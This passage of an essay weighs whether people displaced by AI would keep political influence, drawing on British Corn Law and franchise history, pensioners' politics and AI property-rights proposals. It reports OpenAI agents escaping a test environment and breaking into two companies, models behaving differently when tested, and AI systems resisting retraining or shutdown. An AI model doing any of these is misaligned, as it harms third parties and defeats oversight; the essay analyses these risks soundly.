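A third study, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models' estimates of what other people want agree with one another. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that $20 would make up for getting the lamp instead of the chair. No single set of scores reproduced the models' answers faithfully. An AI system that spent money on someone's behalf could therefore get that person's wishes wrong without having any aims of its own.

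On this evidence, present models have consistent leanings when asked to choose, but these may have little effect on what they do. That is mildly reassuring about present systems. It also means Grace is right about how little anyone knows, because the best available method for measuring a model's values does not reliably predict its behaviour.

### Choosing the newcomers' values

People have one advantage that earlier displaced groups lacked, because they partly decide what AI systems value. Weavers had no say in the character of mill owners. The nearest precedent may be China after the Manchu conquest of 1644, when Chinese scholars taught the Confucian classics to the emperors' sons. The Kangxi emperor, who came to the throne in 1661, studied the classics seriously and governed largely through Confucian institutions. But the scholars began teaching after Manchu armies had killed a great many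 people, and the emperors chose the tutors, whereas AI developers can shape a system's values before it has any power.

There is some evidence that training can shape a model's preferences. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested discounted people's opinions less than those of other outsiders, possibly because of how the models were trained. One reader told Barnett that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, would sign away any legal rights it had if Anthropic asked. The reader meant this as an objection, since such a system would hardly be an independent being. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that correcting a model's outward behaviour will be enough, and propose changing its underlying preferences instead. In one trial, they trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias.

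The people who choose AI's values are mostly the staff of a few companies, though. A clerk who loses her job to an AI system has no more influence over its values than a weaver had over a mill owner's, unless the law gives her some. Companies also have to sell their systems, and one that put the public's interests above its customer's profits might lose the contract to one that did not. And developers can't yet confirm that a model has the values they intended, since it may give all the right answers in a test and act differently at work.

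Shaping values may also wrong the AI systems. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems to be willing servants would violate their autonomy if they came to matter morally. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, say that such systems should be free to explore values other than those people impose, and they particularly object to creating one that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers. This freedom conflicts with safety, because a system free to revise its values could revise the ones that protect people.

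The conflict is less severe if developers teach AI systems concern for people instead of obedience. Barnett compares adjusting an AI system to raising a child, which most people consider harmless until the child has settled aims of its own. Parents can teach a child not to steal or hurt anyone without making it a servant, and an AI system could learn the same rules without existing only to serve. Such a system might treat people well and still give them little say in decisions.

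## Who would remain to take the side of the displaced

Displaced groups seldom won much alone. They did better when people of another class took their side, out of sympathy or because those allies had their own quarrel with the winners. British workers benefited from two such coalitions in the 1840s, though few of them could vote. Parliament made bread cheaper in June 1846 over the opposition of most landowners, and shortened the working day in textile mills in June 1847 when most mill owners were against it.

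### The Corn Laws and the Ten Hours Act

From 1815 the Corn Laws restricted or taxed grain imports. *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws* puts the average duty at 28%. High grain prices meant high rents for landowners and expensive bread for everyone else. Mill owners objected too, because workers needed higher wages when bread cost more, and foreigners who could not sell grain to Britain had less money to spend on British cloth. In the late 1830s manufacturers in Manchester founded the Anti-Corn Law League, which raised large sums and campaigned across the country.

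Sir Robert Peel's Conservatives won the election of 1841 promising to protect farming. In 1846, during the famine in Ireland, Peel repealed the Corn Laws with the opposition's votes, while about two-thirds of his own members of Parliament voted against him. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) uses a model of the 1841 economy to estimate that repeal cut landowners' income by about 3–5% and slightly raised the income of workers and owners of capital. The model also shows the richest tenth of earners losing and everyone else gaining, because everyone else spent a larger share of their income on food.

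Lord George Bentinck and Benjamin Disraeli led the Conservatives who opposed repeal. As West (2025) recounts in *Why Disraeli deserved political oblivion for splitting Peel's Conservatives*, they joined with Whigs, Radicals and Irish MPs to defeat Peel's government on another bill, on the same night that the House of Lords accepted repeal.

Mill workers had been campaigning for a ten-hour day since the early 1830s. Several of their leaders came from outside the mills, including Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent, and Lord Ashley, an aristocrat. A ten-hour bill failed by ten votes in 1846, when Peel was prime minister and opposed the idea, according to Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*. After Peel's fall, John Fielden, a cotton mill owner, brought the bill back in 1847, and it passed with large majorities. From May 1848 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours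 a day. It did not limit men's hours, but campaigners expected mills to stop for everyone once the women and teenagers went home.

The Peel Web, a site on British history, places the dispute within a wider conflict between landowners who wanted factory reform and mill owners who wanted repeal of the Corn Laws. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record for March 1847, includes Bentinck among the MPs who presented petitions for the Ten Hours Bill. Some landowners probably voted for the act to punish the manufacturers, but the campaign for it was far older than the quarrel over repeal, and The Peel Web lists Liberal manufacturers among its supporters. A slump in 1847 had also put many mills on short hours, so a legal limit cost their owners less than usual.

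The workers had allies in Parliament who had little to lose financially by helping them. A landowner's rents did not depend on how long a mill in Lancashire ran, and a mill owner lost nothing when grain became cheaper. Landowners and mill owners were also political rivals, and *Understanding Western Society*, a textbook, says that Tories competed with the middle class for workers' support.

Workers got much less when no powerful group stood to gain. The Chartists, who wanted votes for all men, collected hundreds of thousands of signatures on petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and Parliament rejected all three. Friedrich Engels complained in *The Ten Hours' Bill* that landowners, bankers and merchants were using the workers against the manufacturers, and that the ten-hour act gave workers "merely material" advantages. Engels wanted a revolution, so he had reason to play down reforms, but he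 was right that these allies offered shorter hours and cheaper food without sharing power.

The people displaced by the new machines did worst. In the 1830s Fielden also supported a minimum wage for handloom weavers, but Parliament refused it. The mill workers who won the ten-hour day ran the power looms, and the mills could not operate without them. Their success is good evidence that cross-class coalitions can help workers, but weaker evidence that they help people whose work nobody needs.

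### Fear of revolt

Workers eventually got the vote as well. The share of British men who could vote rose from about 12% before the Reform Act of 1832 to about 17% after it, 33% after the act of 1867 and 55% after the act of 1884. It is not obvious why the rich agreed, since the new voters could tax them.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and a promise of money was not enough to prevent one. Suppose 80 poor people earn 50 each a year and 20 rich people earn 300 each. If the poor could vote, they would tax everyone at 40% and share the proceeds equally among all 100 people. (At a higher rate, people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach.) Each poor person would then have 70 and each rich person 220. A revolution would destroy half the economy and give the rest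 to the poor, who would have 62.5 each.

The rich could keep the vote to themselves and pay the poor the same benefits whenever a revolt was possible, but the poor know the payments would stop once the danger had passed. If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, the promise is worth the equivalent of about 53 a year to someone who values each year 5% less than the one before. That is less than 62.5, so the poor would revolt, and the rich do better to give them the vote. If a revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth about 66, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

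In this model, people who are dangerous only briefly get the vote, while those who are dangerous most of the time get benefits instead. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had by far the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but did not become a full democracy until 1919. In Britain, the Hyde Park riots of July 1866 came shortly before the 1867 act that raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Disraeli, who had led the landowners' resistance in 1846, steered that act through Parliament. The act added far more voters in towns, where his party was weak, than in the countryside, and he lost the next election, which counts against the claim that he wanted the new voters' support.

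Historians disagree about whether a revolution was ever likely in Britain. The best test of whether fear of one mattered uses the Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832. In March 1831 the reform bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301, and the government called an election to get a safer majority. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards candidates who supported reform. By their most cautious method, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains since the previous election, and other methods give larger effects.

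Their later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), examined how MPs voted that March. Rural unrest did not sway them. Urban unrest had some influence, but peaceful campaigning and the prospect of more seats for an MP's own county also mattered. Fear of the rioters therefore seems to have influenced mainly the voters who lived near them. The rioters themselves gained little, since most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

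Many countries have since given all adults the vote, so for them the theory is mostly useful for explaining why the powerful make lasting concessions. Under full automation with human owners, a revolt against automated police might fail or win very little. In the example, if the poor could expect less than 50 each from a revolution, the rich would have no reason to offer them anything.

Displaced people may pose a threat only for a limited time, while police and soldiers are still human. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that they should then distrust promises of regular payments and ask for something harder to take back, such as shares or legal control over AI systems. The model assumes that the vote cannot be taken back. This is usually true, though France took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after its revolution.

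### Divisions among the powerful

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that some of the powerful want more voters for their own benefit. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving jobs, contracts and bribes to the voters who might change sides. Everyone else gets nothing, and public works such as sewers don't get built.

Suppose 100 people can vote, 40 of them might change sides, and a politician has £1,000 to spend. He can give those 40 people £25 each or build a sewer worth £5 to every voter. The other 60 would prefer the sewer, but he can count on their votes anyway, so he gives out the money. If the electorate grows to 1,000 and 400 might change sides, he can give them only £2.50 each. The sewer is now the better way to win votes, and the 60 original voters who would have got nothing are better off for having shared the vote.

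Lizzeri and Persico think conditions in cities gave voters an urgent reason to extend the vote. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed voters as well as the poor. Between 1790 and 1890, local governments' share of all government spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to explain if the rich extended the vote to buy off the poor. But the legalisation of strikes, free schooling and, after 1906, state pensions support Acemoglu and Robinson's account, and Lizzeri and Persico themselves say that both motives could have contributed.

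Displaced people would be more likely to find allies under Lizzeri and Persico's theory than under the theory that elites share power because they fear revolt. If AI companies won favours from governments, other rich people, such as owners of shops, farms or hotels, might want ordinary voters on their side. They would have most reason to if they and those voters faced a problem that the rich could not pay to solve for themselves alone. An engineered disease might be one, but bad schools would not, since the rich can pay for their own. Displaced people would also need votes that still affected what governments did, because the reformers in Lizzeri and Persico's theory wanted voters who could discipline politicians.

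### Rising groups and protection from the state

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think the other theories have the motive for democratisation backwards. They argue that merchants and manufacturers who grow rich under an undemocratic government demand a share of power because they fear it will confiscate their wealth. Landowners resist because voters could tax their land and they cannot move it. So income inequality, which usually means that a new class is getting rich, should favour democracy, while inequality in land ownership should work against it.

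China in 1880 had an estimated Gini coefficient of 0.24, because nearly everyone was poor, while Britain in 1867 had one of 0.51. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. In data going back to 1850, countries with very unequal incomes were four to six times as likely to become democratic in a given year as countries with very equal ones. Countries with very unequal rural land ownership were eight to twelve times less likely to do so than countries with very equal land ownership.

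In their strictest test, which adjusted for fixed differences between countries and for the year, Ansell and Samuels found that neither effect was statistically significant, though the adjustment also removed about a third of their cases. Historical figures on inequality are also rough. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a Gini coefficient of 0.627 for England and Wales in 1871, far above the figure Ansell and Samuels use for Britain four years earlier.

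Displaced workers have no part in this theory, because they are getting poorer. The rising group today would be the owners of AI, who might want courts and constitutional limits to protect their own property. Small savers could benefit from the same rules, but the owners would not need to share power more widely. Owners who could not move their data centres out of a government's reach would, like the landowners, have good reason to fear a majority that wanted to tax them.

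In each of these theories, people without power gained it when somebody powerful feared them, needed them against a rival, or wanted the same protection they did. If AI displaces everyone who works, it matters a great deal who would still have such motives.

### Counting the unaffected

To find potential allies, one can divide a country's people by where their money comes from, and then ask of each group whether that income depends on other people's wages. These are rough figures for the United States in 2025, from official statistics:

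| Out of 100 people aged 16 or over | Number | Main sources of income | Does it depend on others' wages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In paid work | 60 | Wages | Yes, through customers and taxes |
| Retired | 20 | Social Security, savings, private pensions | Largely |
| Students, carers, disabled people, people seeking work | 20 | Relatives' wages, benefits | Almost entirely |

The 40 people out of 100 who have no job can still depend on other people's wages. Taxes on wages provide about nine-tenths of the income of Social Security, the federal pension scheme. If taxable wages fell by half, that income would fall by about 45%, and the government would have to borrow, cut pensions or tax something else. Other benefits depend on wages almost as heavily, because individual income tax and payroll taxes supply over four-fifths of federal revenue. Some people without jobs also rely on a relative's wages,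 so a student whose mother loses her job may have to leave college.

The table has no row for people who live on capital because few Americans of working age do. Replacing a wage of $60,000 with investments that pay 4% a year would require $1.5 million. Perhaps one American household in eight is worth that much, even counting its home.

About 58% of American families owned some shares in 2022, mostly through retirement accounts, but half of those families held less than about $52,000 worth. At 4%, $52,000 pays about $2,100 a year. If AI tripled both the value of the shares and the income from them, they would pay about $6,200, which would help but would not be enough to live on. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares held by Americans, the richest 1% own about half, and the poorer half own about 1%.

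Even large shareholders differ in how much they depend on other people's wages. The owner of a supermarket chain needs customers who earn money, and a landlord needs tenants who do. The owner of a company that sells AI to other businesses needs wage earners less directly, and an owner whose machines supplied everything he wanted would not need them at all. Owners of shops and housing are therefore the most promising allies among the rich, somewhat as landowners were for the mill workers. But landowners in 1847 still had most of their income, while a landlord whose tenants had stopped paying would be losing income too. He might sell the flats and buy AI shares instead of campaigning for his tenants.

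The law also reserves some jobs for people. Only a person can be a judge, a juror or a member of Congress, and federal rules require two pilots on an airliner. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. About a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their job, but a licence often protects only the right to approve work. If an AI system drafts contracts and a licensed lawyer has to check them, one lawyer may be able to approve what ten used to write.

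Protected workers depend on others' wages too. Taxes pay judges' salaries, and therapists need patients who can afford appointments. By this reasoning, mass displacement would leave unharmed only those who own a great deal of capital that does not depend on ordinary customers.

### No allies or a majority

People disagree about whether the displaced would have allies if AI took nearly everyone's work. Some conclude that they would have nobody to turn to. The mill workers' allies, such as Lord Ashley, had money, seats in Parliament and no fear for their own livelihoods. An accountant who has just lost her job cannot give a lorry driver the same help. Lawyers looking for work would charge less, but they would also have less money to donate.

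Another possible conclusion is that the displaced would not need outside help. Handloom weavers and telephone operators were small minorities, and most weavers could not vote. If AI displaced most workers, they would make up most of the adult population. They could vote, and some would know how to draft laws, run ministries and publish newspapers. People displaced in the past often lacked such skills and depended on better-educated sympathisers.

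The second conclusion is stronger while votes and human officials still matter, so it depends heavily on timing. It also depends on people seeing themselves as one group before most of them have lost anything. In the table, 60 out of 100 adults have jobs. Displaced workers would become a majority only after 51 of those 60, or 85%, had lost their jobs, and by then strikes would be almost useless. If the 20 retired people also feared for their pensions and voted with them, 31 displaced workers would be enough. A majority that forms in time therefore has to include many people who still have work.

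Staggered displacement makes it harder for workers to act together. Suppose AI replaces bookkeepers this year and electricians in ten years. Electricians now pay less for bookkeeping, and a tax to compensate the bookkeepers would come partly out of electricians' wages. By the time AI replaces the electricians, the bookkeepers have spent years on low pay and may have little to contribute. Each group would have a reason not to help the other, even though both would have gained by acting together at the start.

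People who don't know who will be displaced first have more reason to cooperate, because they might need the protection themselves. This makes it easier to agree on a general scheme before displacement is far advanced. Once the order is clear, people who would be displaced later have less to gain from such a scheme. In the United States, the order may already be getting clearer, since the losses so far fall mostly on people in their early twenties looking for office work.

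### What the public thinks

Mint reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will make it harder for people to find work, but fewer than a third fear for their own jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Roughly 40% of Americans expect trouble for others but not for themselves. They could become the allies the displaced need, since they have jobs, votes and some sympathy. They could also do nothing, because they see it as somebody else's problem. Polls cannot show which they would do, because telling a pollster you are worried takes no effort.

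Experiments are more useful, though the clearest ones predate ChatGPT. In three survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that machines threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. People may respond differently now that they can watch an AI system do their own work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that alarm about automation leads to support for redistribution.

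Regulating AI seems to be more popular than raising taxes to help the displaced. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI down. It is hard to know how firm that support is, because few respondents had anything to lose from such rules. Landowners supported the ten-hour working day for a similar reason. Higher taxes, by contrast, would take money from the people whose votes the displaced need.

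Politicians who might be expected to speak for workers are already divided. *AI's economic reckoning*, a newsletter, reports that the most senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee called for a freeze on building data centres, while moderate Democrats argue that the country must keep building to stay ahead of China. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, says his party must not let "the AI money silence us". Supporters of the industry are paying for political campaigns, so the Democrats are divided partly because one side has much more money.

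### The letter from AI company employees

Help could also come from people who work for the winners. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories, who include senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the text.

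A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has long favoured rapid progress. He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

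The prisoner's dilemma in the article's title is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Suppose two companies would both prefer slowing down together to racing. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff to the other, so both race. A government that can check on both companies and punish cheating removes the reason to race. This explains why people would ask for limits on their own employers, and why the employers might agree.

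The letter shows that some people on the winning side will speak up before they have lost anything. Like the mill owner Fielden, the signatories know their industry and could lose from limits on it. They also have leverage for now, because their companies would struggle to replace them.

But the letter is about the danger of AI doing AI research, and its signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown or for help for displaced workers. They are also a small fraction of those companies' employees. Many employees own shares in their company, so a slowdown that protected clerks' jobs could cost them money. Their leverage may not last either. The letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that managed it would need its researchers' agreement much less.

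So the employees and displaced workers share an interest in slower AI progress, as landowners and mill workers shared an interest in limiting working hours. Slower progress would give workers more time to change jobs or retire, whatever the signatories' reasons for wanting it. But the letter gives displaced workers no reason to expect support on other questions, such as who should own AI or pay for the losses.

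### Persuasion by AI

A group that wants allies has to persuade them, and in the past people had to do the persuading. Oastler spoke at meetings, volunteers carried petitions from door to door, and Hansard records that in February 1847 petitions for the Ten Hours Bill came from "an immense number of places". Someone with money could hire speakers, but a popular cause had more speakers, and they worked unpaid.

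AI may weaken that advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and others, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuaders who were human had cash prizes to win, and some had weeks to prepare. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, agreement rose by these amounts:

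| Persuader | Average rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the main experiments clearly did better than the AI average. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with those who had a neutral chat, participants who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

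The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its false claims persuaded people about as well as its true ones, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation, and they responded as the participants did, average agreement months later would be about 0.2 points higher. That could matter in a very close vote, but campaigns would struggle to get so many people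 to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot, as the participants were paid to do. People who talk to an AI system every day might change their minds more, but the study did not test this.

Displaced workers could use the same tools. A small union that could never afford canvassers might be able to afford thousands of automated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help charities and local campaigners against richer rivals, but it would help those rivals too. When both sides have equally persuasive systems, the side that can afford to reach more people probably gains.

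The companies that build the systems would have a further advantage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A landowner in 1847 could not stop a mill worker from speaking at a meeting. A union campaigning for a tax on AI companies might have to rely on those companies for its best advocate, or use a weaker model it could run itself.

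## Groups that kept influence after their economic role shrank

Displaced people would need fewer allies if they could keep their influence, as some groups have. British landowners governed the country for decades after industry had outgrown farming, and retired people, who mostly do no paid work, are among the voters politicians least like to offend. Both are exceptions to the claim that a group without economic use must lose its influence. Whether people in general could keep influence under advanced AI depends on why these two groups kept theirs.

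### The British landed aristocracy

Farming produced about a fifth of Britain's national income in 1851 and about 6% in 1901. Cheap American grain pushed rents down by roughly a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s, and by much more in the wheat-growing counties. Even so, men from landed families held most seats in the House of Commons until the 1880s and most posts in nearly every cabinet until 1906. Lord Salisbury, who owned about 20,000 acres, was prime minister until 1902 and sat in the House of Lords throughout.

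The British aristocracy's influence depended partly on property. In the 1870s about 4,200 people owned more than half the land in England and Wales, according to an official survey. Some of that land contained coal or had cities built on it, so its owners profited from the industry that was overtaking farming. Income from property also gave them time for politics, since members of Parliament received no salary until 1911. The law supported their influence too, because a peer's eldest son inherited his seat in the Lords, and the Lords could reject any bill.

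The House of Lords lost its power to block most bills after using it to protect its members' own money. In 1909 the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes, partly to pay for old-age pensions. The Lords rejected his budget by 350 votes to 75, although they had left tax bills alone for generations. The Liberals stayed in office after two general elections in 1910, and the king agreed to create as many new peers as they needed to win a vote in the Lords. In August 1911 the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. Under the Act they could delay tax bills for only a month and most other bills for about two years.

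The act left the peers their land. Lloyd George's land taxes raised little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920. Death duties did more damage. Their top rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949, and many families sold their estates. Others moved into finance and industry. By 1896 about a quarter of peers were company directors, often because a title reassured investors. Investing in industry was risky, though. The seventh Duke of Devonshire put a fortune into steel and shipbuilding at Barrow-in-Furness and died in 1891 with debts of around £2 million.

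In England, the aristocracy's property has lasted far longer than its power. In 2019 the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated that aristocrats and gentry still owned about 30% of the country, though by then Parliament had removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House of Lords. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understands, the aristocracy ended up a little poorer even in absolute terms. That is probably true of families who sold when land was cheap, but not of the Grosvenors, who kept their land in Mayfair and Belgravia in London.

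### Retired people

About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that older Americans owe much of their influence to Social Security. Congress created the program in 1935, but few people received payments until the 1950s. Before then, according to Harvard Magazine, old people were among the country's poorest and least politically powerful groups. In the 1950s they still took less part in politics than younger people.

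Pensions gave older Americans enough money to stop working, which left them time for politics, and a shared reason to watch what Congress did. They also gave campaigners and politicians a large group with a common interest to organise. AARP, now the biggest organisation for older Americans, was founded in 1958. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, class and race make less difference to political activity among older Americans than among other age groups. Richer people are usually more politically active, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer pensioners were more active than richer ones on the issue of Social Security, because they depended on it more.

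Older Americans were also becoming better educated and healthier over the same decades, so pensions cannot explain all of the rise in their activity. The effect of payments is easier to isolate in the 1930s. The 1935 act also funded Old-Age Assistance, a payment to destitute old people, and each state ran its own version. *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* used the differences between states and found that more generous payments raised turnout, even though caseworkers examined recipients' lives closely, which might have put them off politics.

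Votes protect American pensioners better than the law does. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers who pay into Social Security do not acquire a property right to its benefits, so Congress can cut them. But when the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, in May 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 within days for a resolution opposing the cuts.

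Pensioners could not win alone. If 20 adults in 100 are retired and three-quarters of them vote, while 60% of the other 80 vote, there are 15 retired voters and 48 others. The retired would lose badly if the 48 saw pensions purely as a cost, but most of the 48 expect to grow old, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. Poor families had no such advantage in 1996, when Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to them, because most voters did not expect to need that aid.

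Payments to a group are least secure when its members have no votes and nobody else expects to join it. Japan's samurai lived on hereditary stipends, which took about a third of the new government's revenue after 1868. A conscript army replaced them as soldiers from 1873. In 1876 the government made them exchange their stipends for bonds, which soon lost value to inflation. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

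### Would owning capital be enough?

Full automation could leave people in the landowners' position, living on what they own. In an essay that draws on the aristocracy's decline, Millidge doubts that ownership would keep them in charge. The industrial revolution created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and landowners had no particular skill at choosing among them. Investors today have a similar problem, because a fund that tracks the stock market holds firms that are already large, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from firms the fund does not yet hold.

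Investors also cannot tell in advance how much a new venture will earn, so they cannot charge it all it could pay, and whoever runs the venture keeps some of the gain. If AI agents run it and can keep what they earn, they begin to build up their own capital. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how owners might agree to this. In its proposal, AI systems would act through companies that people own, and an owner whose company was doing well might pay the systems a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals.

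If the existing owners capture a share k of the new wealth in each round of growth, and each round dwarfs the wealth that came before, they own about k^n of the total after n rounds. Their share takes 69 rounds to halve if k is 99%, but only seven to fall below 1% if k is 50%. Millidge thinks the real value of k is probably below 50%. He also expects people to lose control before ownership, as with the haulage firm, because managers know far more about a firm than its shareholders do.

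One reader of the essay replied that the aristocracy declined because the industrialists were working for themselves. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, a family with 1% of the world's capital would in effect employ 1% of the world's industrialists, all working to make the family richer. This is the best objection to Millidge, but it holds only if AI systems are as loyal as their makers intend. Even if they are, people who own no capital would not be protected. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would still matter after full automation, since resources would still be finite and many parties would still trade. That is compatible with Millidge's argument, because capital could become more important while its original owners held a shrinking share of it.

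### Reasons to respect human property

These arguments about capital assume that somebody still enforces ownership. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this in *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person wants low prices and protection from theft and violence, and need not care much whether the locals share her values. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings at the edge of a very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. At a return of 5% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $1.3 million in a century.

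Hanson's argument is strongest if AI systems that took people's property would put their own at risk. History has examples for and against. In Portugal, the Inquisition arrested merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign traders who had lent to these merchants could not recover the money and became reluctant to deal with other Portuguese merchants. In 1942, the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast. Many had only days to sell their farms and shops, and got a fraction of their value. Property law kept working for everyone else. The Portuguese merchants were central to their country's trade, whereas Japanese Americans were about 0.1% of the population. Taking property from a group seems to cost others most when they do a lot of business with it. People living on savings in an AI economy might do very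 little business with others.

The Portuguese example comes from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which argues that people and AI systems would both gain from stable property and contract law. Today the law treats an AI system as its maker's property. A company will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system that expects this has a reason to resist. Each side then does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights that companies have to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. People could then trade computing power for medical discoveries, for example, and each side would lose future trade by attacking the other. Courts could also fine an AI system that owned property.

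Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. The cost of war protects people less as AI grows stronger. If AI systems had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 2%, they could expect about 93% from fighting and would have no reason to accept a peace that left people more than about 7%.

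Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system would have to be extremely powerful before it would lose so little by fighting people, partly because people facing defeat could destroy what they owned. They would also make an AI system's rights conditional on its not improving itself without supervision or buying weapons and political influence. But they concede that their scheme stops working if people have nothing left to offer. People could sell land and other resources for a while, after which peace would depend on human labour still being worth something to AI systems. They make the same comparative advantage argument as Noah Smith, and it fails if AI systems run short of something people also need, such as energy, so property rights would be weakest when people had become economically useless.

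Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's coauthors, complains that many models of an AI economy take property rights as given. He expects those rights to break down by default and wants researchers to study when and how they have broken down before. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) illustrates his complaint. It describes an economy in which people and AI systems accumulate machines side by side "as long as" the AI systems respect human property. The paper states this condition openly but does not explain why it would hold.

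Jan Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that owning a house or a share often means that a state or a company keeps an entry in a database. The entry has value because a state can notice violations, has the force to respond and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. An economic model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes a great deal about who governs. Kulveit's criticism is convincing, but it does not show that people would lose their property. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he had no conclusive account of how people would stop collecting "some small rent forever", and said that keeping them alive might be very cheap.

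### What would remain in each scenario

All of these supports survive partial automation. Workers who have kept their jobs may even see displaced people the way pensioners' children see pensioners. But displaced people do not yet have an organisation like AARP. In the United States, a large membership formed around a payment that already existed, so an early payment to displaced people might help create the group that later defends it.

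Under full automation with human owners, property would still protect people who had enough of it, because the largest owners would want courts that uphold it. But those owners could shrink small holdings without confiscating anything, for example by having companies issue new shares that only the rich could afford. Votes would matter as long as the people who controlled the machines obeyed the result. The fact that everyone expects to grow old would help much less, because owners would not expect to be poor in old age and so would have little reason to see payments to others as insurance for themselves.

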